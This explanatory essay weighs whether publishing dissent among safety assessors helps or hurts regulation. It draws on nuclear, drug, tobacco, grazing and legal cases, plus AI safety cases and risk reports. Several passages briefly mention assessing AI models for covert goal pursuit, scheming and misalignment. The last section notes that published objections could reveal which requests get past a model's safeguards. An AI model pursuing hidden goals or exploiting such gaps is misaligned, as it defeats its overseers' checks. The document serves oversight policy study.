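# Does Publishing Disagreement Among Safety Assessors Strengthen or Weaken AI Regulation?

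## What exposing disagreement among safety assessors means

Exposing disagreement among safety assessors means putting on the public record that some of them did not share the official conclusion about a technology's safety. This issue arises whenever a government or company must decide whether something dangerous, such as a reactor, a new drug or a powerful AI model, is safe enough. Several people usually study the evidence, and they often disagree, but somebody has to settle on one answer. An assessor may think that answer is wrong, or that the evidence does not support it. The question is whether the public should see that objection, and if so, when and in what form.

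An assessor who calls a safety finding wrong believes the system is dangerous, while one who calls it unsupported may think the system is probably safe but that nobody has shown it. How much this weaker objection matters depends on the burden of proof, the rule for who must show what before an activity is allowed or restricted. If the developer must prove safety, a gap in the evidence is enough to refuse permission, but the same gap may make no difference if the regulator must prove danger.

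### The assessors and their documents

A safety assessor is anyone whose job is to judge whether a system is safe enough. Examples include a regulator's engineer, a professor on an advisory panel, an expert who supplies a probability, and a researcher at METR, an independent group that tests AI models and checks their developers' claims.

Assessors often argue about safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A recent example from AI is Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

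A safety case has four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define what counts as safe enough. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, the risk becomes unacceptable when the chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more reaches one in ten million per year. The arguments connect the objectives to the evidence, such as test results. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who may use the system and with what monitoring. Assessors can disagree about any of these parts. One may accept every test result but deny that the tests resemble real use, and another may think the risk limit is too lax.

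The developer normally writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to whoever decides, perhaps a company's board or a regulator. The review can be a formality. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise in rubber-stamping a conclusion. A recorded objection is at least some evidence that the reviewer did not approve the case automatically.

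A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In one evaluation, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic, the model's developer, describes the test in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An evaluation supplies evidence but does not settle whether the model is safe enough, and two assessors can interpret the same score differently.

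A risk report is an AI developer's published assessment of its safeguards and its models' catastrophic risks. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, the section on misaligned AI (models that act against their developers' intentions) rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The Centre for the Governance of AI observes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that such reports increase transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

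External review is a written assessment of a safety case or risk report by people outside the developer. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

### Uncertainty, spread and dissent

Public argument about expert disagreement often confuses three things that a regulator should distinguish. The first is a single expert's uncertainty. For example, an engineer at a hypothetical gas terminal might estimate the chance that its main tank ruptures in a given year at 1 in 100,000, and add that the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Publishing her range exposes no disagreement, because it reflects only her own uncertainty. The hedges in Anthropic's report,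 where one thing is "very unlikely" and another "somewhat unlikely", are of the same kind.

The regulator then asks two more engineers through expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgments, with their uncertainty, from individual experts. One answers 1 in a million and the other 1 in 1,000. The regulator will probably want a single number, which requires aggregation, the combining of several experts' judgments into one. The median of the three engineers' best guesses is 1 in 100,000, but the arithmetic mean is about 1 in 3,000 because the highest estimate dominates it. With a legal limit of 1 in 10,000, the terminal passes if the regulator uses the median and fails if it uses the mean. A regulator who publishes only the combined figure hides both the spread of the estimates and how much the choice of formula mattered.

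Dissent is a recorded judgment by an assessor that departs from the official or majority conclusion. A spread of estimates does not always lead to dissent. The engineer who said 1 in 1,000 might still support the license because the tank stands ten miles from the nearest house. And two engineers who both say 1 in 100,000 can disagree about whether that risk is acceptable. Dissent can also be partial, as METR's was. A headline saying that reviewers had disputed Anthropic's safety report would have been accurate but would have misled most readers.

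The distinction matters because more data may shrink one expert's uncertainty but do little to narrow a spread among experts who are answering different questions. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) draws on earlier studies of people labeling text, in which a majority vote could erase systematic differences between the labelers and some disagreements persisted even after researchers collected more ratings or supplied more context. Labeling text is very different from estimating accident rates, so these studies are suggestive at most, but a persistent split among safety assessors can also mean that the standard is vague. The problem is deeper in AI because, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control. Without a shared way to measure this,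 assessors can disagree indefinitely in good faith.

### The forms that exposure takes

Disagreement reaches the public in at least seven ways, which differ in how much they reveal and in who controls the release.

| Form | What the public sees | Who usually controls release |
|---|---|---|
| Individual estimates | Each expert's number, with or without a name | The body that ran the elicitation |
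| Split vote | A count, sometimes with names | The agency that convened the panel |
| Minority statement | The reasons of those who lost the argument | The panel or its parent body |
| Staff objection | An employee's formal case against the agency's position | The agency |
| Released memo | An argument written for colleagues | A court, a legislature, or the agency itself |
| Outside review | A judgment from people with no part in the decision | The reviewer, within terms agreed beforehand |
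| Leak | Whatever the leaker selects | The leaker |

Split votes are familiar from drug regulation, where advisory committees of outside experts often vote in public on questions from the regulator. A vote shows how many members disagreed but not why, and a minority statement explains their reasons. A consensus statement, by contrast, reports only what a group of experts agreed on, so readers cannot tell whether a missing point was never raised or never settled. Staff may also have formal ways to object. Employees of the US nuclear regulator can file a non-concurrence against a draft document or a differing professional opinion against an established agency position.

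Outside reviews look like the freest of these forms except for leaks, but their freedom depends a good deal on the reviewers' contract with the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. They report that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions, and readers know about these terms and the outcome only from the reviewers' own disclosure.

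How much to publish is a separate choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of disclosure for evaluators who work inside an AI company: nothing, a bare statement that a review took place, a summary report, and a detailed report with the evidence and reasoning. Either type of report could include unresolved disagreements between evaluator and developer. Some agreements might also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings. If the developer used it, the public would learn only that a review took place, its purpose, and its dates.

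Rules can also make one group's objections public while keeping another's internal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an external reviewer to address whether it disagrees with any key claim in a risk report, and why, in a written report that the company asks it to publish. Feedback from Anthropic's own staff goes to the board and the company's oversight trust. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than a hundred signatories, goes further and calls on companies to encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports little consensus on how developers should disclose or act on the results of external assessments.

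### Before, with or after the decision

An assessor's objection that is published before the regulator decides can still change the decision, but it also invites lobbying. If the objection is published with the decision, readers can compare the two, and the regulator can explain why it rejected the objection. Publishing it afterward is too late to affect the original decision, but may force the regulator to reconsider or help whoever handles a similar case next.

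Under Anthropic's current procedure, a reviewer's public disagreement will usually arrive after the executives have decided. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy approve a risk report, which then goes to the board and the trust. External reviewers get a copy within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. METR's two reviews of the August 2026 report are dated October 20 and November 5. Anthropic says it will try to work toward having the full review finished before the board looks at the report.

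Much disagreement also disappears, for legitimate reasons, before outsiders can see it. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the two sides exchanged drafts and evidence, and both the report and the review were revised several times. After such a process, the published documents contain only the disagreements the parties could not resolve. A short list of disagreements may therefore mean that the developer fixed the problems or that the reviewer gave way. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who depend on a developer for future work have an incentive to soften their findings.

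### What counts as stronger or weaker regulation

Whether disclosure "strengthens" regulation depends on what regulation is supposed to deliver. Four outcomes matter here, and they can move in different directions.

The most obvious way publishing disagreement could strengthen regulation is by improving decisions, so that regulators more often permit what is safe and stop what is not. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether most decisions were right. The usable evidence is more modest, such as whether an objection revealed an error or changed a license condition. Objections also need some way to influence the decision. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators' findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

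Publishing disagreement can also affect whether rules survive attack in court, in the legislature or under a new government. Opponents of a rule sometimes exaggerate or create scientific disagreement to delay regulation, a tactic known as manufactured doubt. A real dissent is useful to them. But a regulator that has already published the dissent and answered it is harder to embarrass with it.

The third outcome is public trust in an agency and support for its rules. When an agency admits a dispute, people may trust it more but support its rule less firmly. More trust is not always better, either. Charnock and colleagues note that announcing a review without its findings could create a false sense of security.

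The last outcome is whether assessors keep speaking candidly. Charnock and colleagues see a risk that a company's employees will censor themselves in front of evaluators, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot observe. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, worry that published criticism of a safety case could discourage companies from sharing the next one. Candor is probably the hardest of the four outcomes to measure, because there is no record of the objections people were afraid to write down.

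Suppose the gas terminal comes before a panel of seven assessors. Five accept the operator's safety case. Two object that it relies on leak detectors that nobody has tested in freezing weather. The regulator grants the license and publishes the vote, the objection and all seven names. An engineer at a terminal further north reads the objection and sends in maintenance records showing that the same type of detector ices up. The regulator improves its decision by adding a requirement to heat the detectors. But the operator challenges the requirement in court, quoting the five assessors who thought the detectors adequate, and one of the two dissenters loses a consulting client. The following year's panel votes unanimously, and nobody can tell whether its members all agreed or some kept their objections to themselves.

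People who have studied real cases give three answers. Some hold that publishing disagreement strengthens regulation, because outsiders can find errors only in reasoning they can read, and officials take more care when they must answer objections in public. Others hold that it weakens regulation, because it gives opponents of a rule arguments to use against it, unsettles the public and leads assessors to keep their doubts to themselves. A third group holds that the effect depends on when the regulator publishes the disagreement, whose names it includes and whether it replies to the objection. In the terminal case, if the regulator had published the reasons but withheld the names, it would still have heard from the engineer in the north, and the dissenter might have kept her client.

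## The case that publishing disagreement strengthens regulation

Supporters of publication make four arguments, and a regulator could accept any of them without the others. They argue that outsiders will catch errors, that officials will take more care, that a text every expert can sign tends to leave out the worst outcomes, and that an agency loses more trust when a dispute leaks than when the agency discloses it.

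Much of the case comes from two researchers. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, argues that expert advice should be "plural and conditional". Plural advice gives several reasonable interpretations of the evidence, and conditional advice states the assumptions behind each. At the gas terminal, the five assessors in the majority might have written that the leak detectors are adequate if the site rarely freezes. The two dissenters might have written that nobody can tell whether the detectors are adequate until someone tests them in the cold. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, spent two decades eliciting probabilities from scientists and explained when the method makes sense in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk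 based partly on that paper, Morgan says it is generally better to show the range of experts' judgments than to combine them.

### Outsiders need to know where to look

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and an outside engineer with limited time cannot recheck all of it. She can use a published objection to decide which pages to check. This can improve a decision only if she knows something the panel did not and the regulator can still act on what she reports.

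Morgan's interviews with experts brought out the kind of detail that outsiders could check. Morgan usually brought a junior colleague who had just reviewed the literature and could point out when an expert's answer conflicted with a group's published results. Sometimes the expert had forgotten the work, but more often they knew about it and discounted it, for example because they doubted how the group had calibrated its instrument. A consensus statement would probably omit that doubt, but if the regulator published it, the group could respond or check the instrument.

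Stirling cites two past cases in which dissenters were the first to warn of a danger that nobody had yet formally listed as a possible risk. One warning was that seemingly inert chemicals were damaging the ozone layer. The other was that spongiform encephalopathies, the brain diseases that include mad cow disease, might spread in unexpected ways. But Stirling chose these cases knowing that the dissenters had been right. Without a count of the warnings that turned out to be wrong, the cases cannot show how often listening to a dissenter is worthwhile.

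A better test would be to track many published objections and see what outsiders did with them. If outsiders found errors just as often in steps that no assessor had questioned, the objections would not be guiding their search. Outsiders might also lack the data to check the objections, which is a serious possibility in AI because the developer usually holds the test records and controls access to the model.

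### Having to answer an objection

A regulator who overrules an assessor in private may never have to explain why. Supporters of publication assume that regulators reason more carefully when they expect readers to compare the objection with the decision, and that some will change their minds when they try to answer the objection in writing.

Stirling's model for publishing disagreement is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets British interest rates. Its reports set out members' contrasting recommendations and explain why they differ, whereas scientific committees often spend hours negotiating a single interpretation. Stirling, who has taken part in setting standards for toxic substances, thinks that accepting the differences and documenting the reasons would often be more accurate, and possibly quicker. Interest rates are an easier case, though, because the Bank's committee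 votes again within weeks and soon sees new inflation figures. A regulator may license a reactor for decades without ever learning which assessor was right.

Written reasons can also show that assessors were answering different questions. One may have asked whether a technology is safe, another whether it is tolerable, and a third whether it is worse than what we have now. A regulator that notices this can stop arguing about the evidence and say openly which question the law requires it to answer.

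Officials often object that decision-makers need a single answer. In 1999, with funding from Unilever, Stirling and colleagues mapped how leading science advisers' rankings of options for genetically modified crops depended on the way they framed the problem. Civil servants said that results in this form would be "absolutely no use". But when Stirling presented them to Mo Mowlam, the cabinet minister responsible, she immediately saw the value of having the alternatives laid out. One minister's reaction is weak evidence, but it suggests that officials can misjudge what their ministers can use.

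This argument would fail if regulators mostly answered published objections with boilerplate. It would also be much weaker if officials gave equally good reasons when their agencies required them to reply in writing to internal objections, because the benefit would then come from the duty to reply, and publication would add little.

### What genuine dissent does to a group

Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether hearing an objection improves people's thinking, and whether it matters that the objector means it. Nemeth recounts two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat at a partitioned table and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000 to "over $525,000". Nemeth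 had picked a case in which people favored low awards, and every participant started below $150,000.

The messages participants saw from the rest of their group were scripted. Two of the other members agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and gave balanced attention to both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position.

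In the second experiment, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed dissenting comments from a script. Nemeth compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one who was known to hold the opposite view, and one who was known to believe what she was arguing. Afterward, participants proposed as many solutions as they could. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones. Even the devil's advocate who believed her own arguments made no significant difference. If this result holds for regulators, an agency will gain less from assigning someone to write the opposing case than from an assessor who really disagrees.

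Unlike the students in Nemeth's groups, members of safety panels are experts who have usually heard the main objections before, and they have reputations to protect and colleagues to face the next day. Disagreement may prompt new thinking more easily in students. However, there is some evidence from working adults in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002), which studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already favor, and real differences of opinion reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

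Broader thinking may not lead to correct decisions, and pain-and-suffering awards can't test whether it does because they have no correct answer. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) used a hiring problem that had one. They asked 135 groups of three to choose among four candidates and divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong favorite hardly ever chose the right candidate. Groups whose members initially disagreed chose correctly significantly more often, even when every member started out wrong, mainly because they discussed the problem more intensively. They did better still if one member had favored the right candidate from the start.

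Other experiments are less encouraging. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues report that in a similar 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus, 12 percent of divided groups found the best option, against 24 percent of groups that began in agreement. In a 2002 experiment, groups with a lone dissenter succeeded 5 percent of the time, against 50 percent for groups in which all three members disagreed, though each fully divided group included someone who already had the right answer. The evidence against devil's advocates is also mixed. Reviews of earlier studies found that the technique improves group decisions. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports an experiment in which groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing investment.

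These experiments varied whether group members disagreed, but none varied whether the public found out. They therefore support recruiting assessors with different views at least as strongly as they support publishing disagreement. Publication might still help by preserving objections that a panel would otherwise negotiate away, and it might embolden others to disagree. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a majority's power lies in its unanimity and that even a mistaken challenger "liberates people".

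Researchers could test the effect of published dissent directly by giving some reviewers a safety case with the dissent attached and others the same case without it. If both groups found the same number of flaws, the experiments on group discussion would be a poor guide to that effect.

### The risks that a consensus leaves out

Suppose ten assessors judge a dam whose failure would kill 10,000 people. Nine put the chance of failure at one in a million per year, which implies 0.01 expected deaths a year. The tenth puts it at one in a thousand, which implies 10. If the regulator gives all ten equal weight, the expected toll is about one death a year, and the tenth assessor's estimate accounts for 99 percent of it. A consensus statement calling failure "extremely unlikely" would fairly represent most of the panel but omit that nearly all the expected harm depends on whether one assessor is right.

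Experts can also agree on a phrase like "very unlikely" without agreeing on the risk. Morgan describes how members of a US Environmental Protection Agency advisory board put numbers on the wording proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied between members by a factor of 10,000. The highest that counted as "not likely" varied by a factor of more than 100,000, and the probabilities given for the two terms overlapped. Reviewers of an AI risk report who all accept that a catastrophe is "very unlikely" may disagree just as widely.

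Individual experts tend to be overconfident. For over two decades, the error ranges on the recommended value for the speed of light excluded today's best measurement. Working toward a consensus may narrow the range further. Morgan, in *Insights from work on expert elicitation and projections*, reports that the consensus judgments of the UN's climate panel may often be narrower than those individual researchers give in interviews. Morgan advises questioning each author separately before the team starts writing together. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, on two flame retardants, also notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than official risk assessments suggest.

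The same problem arises when a regulator relies on a single study. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave very narrow ranges of uncertainty or none, but results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

Averaging does not solve this. If one toxicologist thinks a chemical is harmless below a certain dose and another thinks every dose adds risk, averaging their estimates gives a result that neither believes is correct. Morgan writes that the combined result "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment".

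This argument assumes that the extreme estimates carry information, but some of the spread may be noise. The flame retardant experts thought that misunderstood questions could have affected their answers, and they wanted an "I don't know" box. Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, ask more basically whether such probabilities reflect what scientists believe. Morgan also warns that people can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict anything about it, especially when the outcome depends on human behavior. Much of the risk from AI depends on how people will use it, so a wide range of published estimates may show little more than that nobody knows how large the risk is.

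Readers can also mistake a range of expert views for a poll. Morgan selects experts to cover all the major perspectives in a field, so one outlier among ten does not mean that a tenth of the field shares that expert's view.

Some evidence already counts against this argument. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks* reports that effect in a study of risks to New Zealand bays. If group work usually has this effect, consensus need not lead to overconfidence. A long record of consensus ranges that contained the true value as often as their stated confidence levels implied would be stronger evidence against the argument. Even if the argument is right, a confidential table of estimates would show the regulator the whole range. Publication matters only if regulators would ignore the extreme estimates when nobody else could see them.

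### When a hidden dispute leaks

An agency that keeps a dispute secret would lose trust if the dispute leaked. Disclosure loses less trust on average when the loss from a leak, multiplied by the chance of one, is greater than the loss from disclosure. For example, if a leak does five times as much damage as disclosure, the agency should disclose whenever the chance of a leak is above one in five. Supporters of disclosure think that leaks are common, because panels have many members and courts can order the release of documents. They also expect a leak to do more damage than disclosure, because the public learns about the dispute and the concealment at the same time.

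In Stirling's experience, publishing disagreement also makes political pressure easier to see, whereas single definitive accounts of the science are the "most vulnerable to political manipulation". The main example is Britain's 2003 science review of genetically modified crops, in which Stirling took part. The review reported gaps in knowledge and divergent views, and was described as "neither a red nor ...". Stirling thinks this helped supporters and critics of the technology work together, because neither side had to lose. But the committee's minutes also recorded covert attempts to damage Stirling's career, so the openness exposed the pressure but did not prevent it. By 2010, Britain had not repeated this approach.

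This is one participant's testimony and concerns manipulation more than leaks. The chance of a leak is also hard to estimate, because the public never hears about disputes that stay secret, so the famous leaks make secrecy look riskier than it is. The trust argument would fail if people lost as much confidence when an agency announced a dispute as when a journalist uncovered it. It would also fail for an agency whose disputes almost never get out, though such an agency might have good reasons to publish other than protecting its reputation.

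## The case that publishing disagreement weakens regulation

The case against publication is mostly about how people use published objections. A company can use one to delay a rule, a litigant to overturn a rule, and an attacker to find a weak point. Assessors who expect such readers may write less frankly, and AI developers may stop publishing the safety cases that attract criticism.

### Opponents who need only doubt

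In 1969 someone at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, probably a marketing supervisor, wrote a memo proposing cigarette advertisements with a written defense of smoking. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* quotes the memo's best-known line, "Doubt is our product". The author saw doubt as the most effective answer to the evidence linking smoking to disease, which the public already knew about. The author thought it would be enough to establish a controversy, without proving that cigarettes were safe. The company later developed the advertisements for its Kool brand and tried them on focus groups.

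In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Oreskes and Conway (2011) describe how a loose-knit group of scientists with ties to politics and industry ran campaigns of this kind over four decades. Some who called climate science unsettled had also disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, that coal smoke causes acid rain, and that industrial chemicals damage the ozone layer. *The science of spin* adds asbestos, opioids and brain injuries in American football to the harms that organizations have obscured in this way.

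Industries have delayed regulation without a dissenting safety assessor, but one would have been useful to them. *Turning the tables on industry narratives* lists amplifying minor disagreements among the standard methods for delaying regulation. *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* quotes a book review in *Nature* on another version of this tactic, "stressing dissent where little remains". Readers can discount a paid consultant's doubts more easily than doubts that the regulator's own assessor put in writing, and a company can quote those doubts without misrepresenting what the assessor wrote.

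The damage from published disagreement depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose nine of ten assessors think a pesticide is dangerous. If the regulator must prove danger before banning it, the manufacturer can quote the tenth assessor and argue that the regulator has not made its case. If the manufacturer must prove safety, the tenth opinion is much less useful, because the manufacturer must still answer the other nine. Opponents of a rule therefore try to raise the standard of proof as well as the level of doubt. *Doubt Is Their Product* (Gilbert, 2009), a review of David Michaels's book of that name, describes businesses pressing regulators to explore every bit of uncertainty before they act, "demanding proof rather than precaution".

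The best reply is that companies can cast doubt on the evidence even when official assessors are unanimous. NYU's *Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of Oreskes and Conway's book, notes that the companies turned to this strategy when credible researchers generally agreed and the evidence was against them. When the British government consulted on plain cigarette packaging, two tobacco companies submitted a very large volume of evidence. According to *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, they held published studies to perfectionist criteria, misreported some of them, and left out highly relevant industry research on packaging.

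Secrecy can also help such companies. *The disinformation playbook* describes how they attack whole fields, such as epidemiology, for not making confidential data public. A regulator that withholds its assessors' objections invites the same complaint. An agency also cannot prevent manufactured doubt by keeping its staff quiet if a government can recruit its own dissenters. Many climate scientists accused the US Energy Department of doing this with its 2025 climate report.

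I would expect the marginal effect of a published dissent to be real but smaller than the tobacco story suggests.

Comparing rules that regulators issued over a published dissent with similar rules that had unanimous support would show whether publication helps opponents cast doubt on a rule. If the rules with dissents did not face longer delays, or if the companies' submissions mostly quoted their own consultants, publication would be adding little to the doubt opponents could already raise.

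### Writing for the front page

US law protects some internal disagreement from disclosure. The Freedom of Information Act requires federal agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. One exemption covers the deliberative process privilege, which lets an agency withhold advice, drafts and recommendations that its staff wrote to help it reach a decision.

The Supreme Court explained the privilege in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975). Sears, Roebuck wanted memos in which the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board explained whether to pursue complaints of unfair labor practices. The Court reasoned that the privilege exists to protect the quality of decisions. Advice can affect a decision only if it comes beforehand, so the privilege covers what staff write before the decision and generally not the agency's explanation afterward. The agency had to release memos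 that closed a case because they were final opinions, and the Court did not want agencies to operate under "secret law".

The Court also thought that employees would rarely hold back for fear that their advice would become public if the agency adopted it, because the agency would then have to defend the reasoning and most people are pleased when their suggestions are accepted. Neither reason applies to a dissenter, because the agency has rejected her advice and will not defend it, and publication would show everyone that she lost. The law therefore tends to protect rejected advice from disclosure, but not the reasoning an agency adopts.

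In *United States Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club, Inc.* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the privilege to something close to a safety dispute. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a rule on industrial plants' cooling water intakes, which can trap and kill fish. By law it had to consult two wildlife agencies. In December 2013, staff at both agencies completed draft opinions concluding that the rule was likely to jeopardize protected species. Their superiors decided that "more work needed to be done", shelved the drafts and kept talking to the EPA. In March 2014 the EPA sent the agencies a substantially different rule, which they concluded was unlikely to harm any protected species.

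The Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked for the 2013 drafts and lost by a vote of 7 to 2. Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, repeated the Court's earlier view that officials will not speak candidly if any remark might become "front page news". A document counts as final if the agency treated it as its final view, not merely because it was the last one written on a proposal or prompted another agency to change course. However, an agency cannot hide a final decision by stamping it "draft". According to the Justice Department's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling*, the decision added no new factors to the test.

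This case gives defenders of confidentiality considerable support. Staff objected, the agencies kept negotiating, and the EPA changed its rule, all without publication. Barrett wrote that the process had "worked as it should have". But outsiders could not read the staff's reasons for thinking the first version dangerous, so they could not check whether the second version fixed the problem.

Justice Breyer, in dissent, doubted that disclosing completed draft opinions would make staff less frank, because they already knew such drafts might become public. The wildlife agencies had to share them with private companies that applied for permits, and had often released them in other cases. Breyer also noted that the Fish and Wildlife Service issued only two final opinions finding jeopardy in 6,829 formal consultations between 2008 and 2015. If the public sees only final opinions, it will hardly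 ever see an objection, even if staff raise many in drafts.

The majority cited no measurements of candor. It relied on what an earlier decision had called an "obvious realization". It may well be right that staff are less candid when they expect publication, but this can be tested. Researchers could take internal reviews from before and after an agency began publishing them, remove the dates, and ask specialists to count and grade the criticisms. If the later reviews were just as blunt, that would suggest the privilege rests on a mistake. But staff might have started sharing their worst doubts by telephone instead of writing them down, so the researchers would need to interview them as well.

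### Dissent as evidence in court

A US court can strike down a rule if the agency's conclusions do not follow rationally from the facts it found. Challengers like to quote the agency's own scientists, whose expertise the agency can hardly dispute. An agency lawyer might therefore prefer that the scientists keep their objections private, or not write them down at all.

A fight over cattle grazing shows how this works. The Bureau of Land Management oversees grazing on more than 160 million acres of public land in the western United States. In 2006 it loosened its rules, giving ranchers rights over water and shared ownership of structures such as fences, and giving other members of the public less say. The bureau also gave itself up to 24 months to respond to certain violations, instead of having to act by the next grazing year. It would then have to spread any grazing cut of more than 10 percent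 over five years.

The bureau's own experts had objected twice. In 2002 a first team warned that restricting public participation would lead to "poorer land management decisions". In 2003 a second team, which included biologists, a hydrologist and a soil scientist, predicted slow, long-term harm to wildlife. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Western Watersheds Project v. Kraayenbrink* (2007), a small group of officials then rewrote the second team's draft and deleted its conclusions about wildlife without comment. They replaced the experts' prediction of lasting damage from the new ownership rights with a prediction of little or no impact. The bureau announced the proposed rules three weeks after the experts had finished, before the rewriting was complete.

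The district court blocked the rules. The bureau dropped its appeal, but two ranching organizations continued and lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Western Watersheds Project v. Kraayenbrink* (2011). The judges found that the bureau "gave short shrift to a deluge of concerns from its own experts" and from other agencies. Staff dissent helped keep the stricter 1995 rules in place.

A manufacturer could attack a new restriction in court by quoting a government scientist who thought it unnecessary, and an environmental group can attack a relaxation by quoting one who thought it dangerous. Any judgment of whether exposure weakens regulation has to count both risks. The grazing case also doesn't show how much the staff's objections mattered on their own, because the Fish and Wildlife Service, the EPA and several states had raised similar concerns, and the bureau had broken a separate law by failing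 to consult the Service.

The bureau's real mistake was to leave the objections unanswered. Environmental law required it to discuss responsible opposing views, but not to agree with them. It eventually responded in a 2006 addendum, saying that the rewriting had corrected errors of law and logic, but the district judge found that this did not answer the main criticisms. For example, the experts had warned that the bureau lacked the money and staff to monitor the land adequately, and the bureau replied that funding was a matter for the annual budget. The bureau had deleted the warnings from the public documents, but they still reached the court because the experts' draft was in the administrative record, and the deletions made the bureau look worse.

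A fair test would sort challenged rules into three groups: those with no recorded dissent, those where the agency answered the dissent, and those where it did not. If courts upheld rules with answered dissent about as often as rules with no recorded dissent, agencies would have a reason to write better answers and little reason to hide objections.

### Developers who stop sharing

An AI developer that publishes safety cases voluntarily can avoid criticism by not publishing the next one, whereas a government agency usually cannot avoid it by declining to explain its rules. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises this risk about its own review, which found important gaps in Google DeepMind's argument.

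Publishing disagreement may discourage openness, because the most open company gives its critics the most to criticize. The reviewers considered Google DeepMind's safety case more explicit about its structure and weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing AI models. Six of them then spent about four person-months looking for flaws in it. If one company publishes a hundred pages and receives twenty objections, while its competitor publishes two pages and receives one, a journalist who counts objections will conclude that the competitor is safer.

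The reviewers tried to reduce the risk by keeping their criticism constructive. They let Google DeepMind comment on a draft, praised it for publishing its tests, and wrote that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field. This approach is sensible, but it does harm if reviewers start softening their conclusions to keep companies willing to share.

Legal requirements to publish would be a firmer answer to the withdrawal argument, since a company could no longer withdraw altogether. It could still write less, though, and a vague safety case might satisfy the law while giving reviewers nothing to test. Companies may also have reasons to tolerate criticism, such as winning the confidence of customers and governments. Anthropic published further risk reports after METR reviewed its 2025 pilot, which is mild evidence against the withdrawal argument, but Anthropic chose to invite reviewers,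 so its response is weak evidence of how other companies would behave. A better test would track how much detail each developer publishes before and after a critical review, and compare it with developers that nobody reviewed. If the reviewed companies published at least as much detail as before, the fear of withdrawal would look exaggerated.

### Objections that help an attacker

The dissenters at the gas terminal objected that nobody had tested its leak detectors in freezing weather. That objection could help an engineer fix the detectors, but it could also help a saboteur time an attack for freezing weather. An AI reviewer might likewise explain exactly which requests get past a model's safeguards, and so help someone who wants to misuse it.

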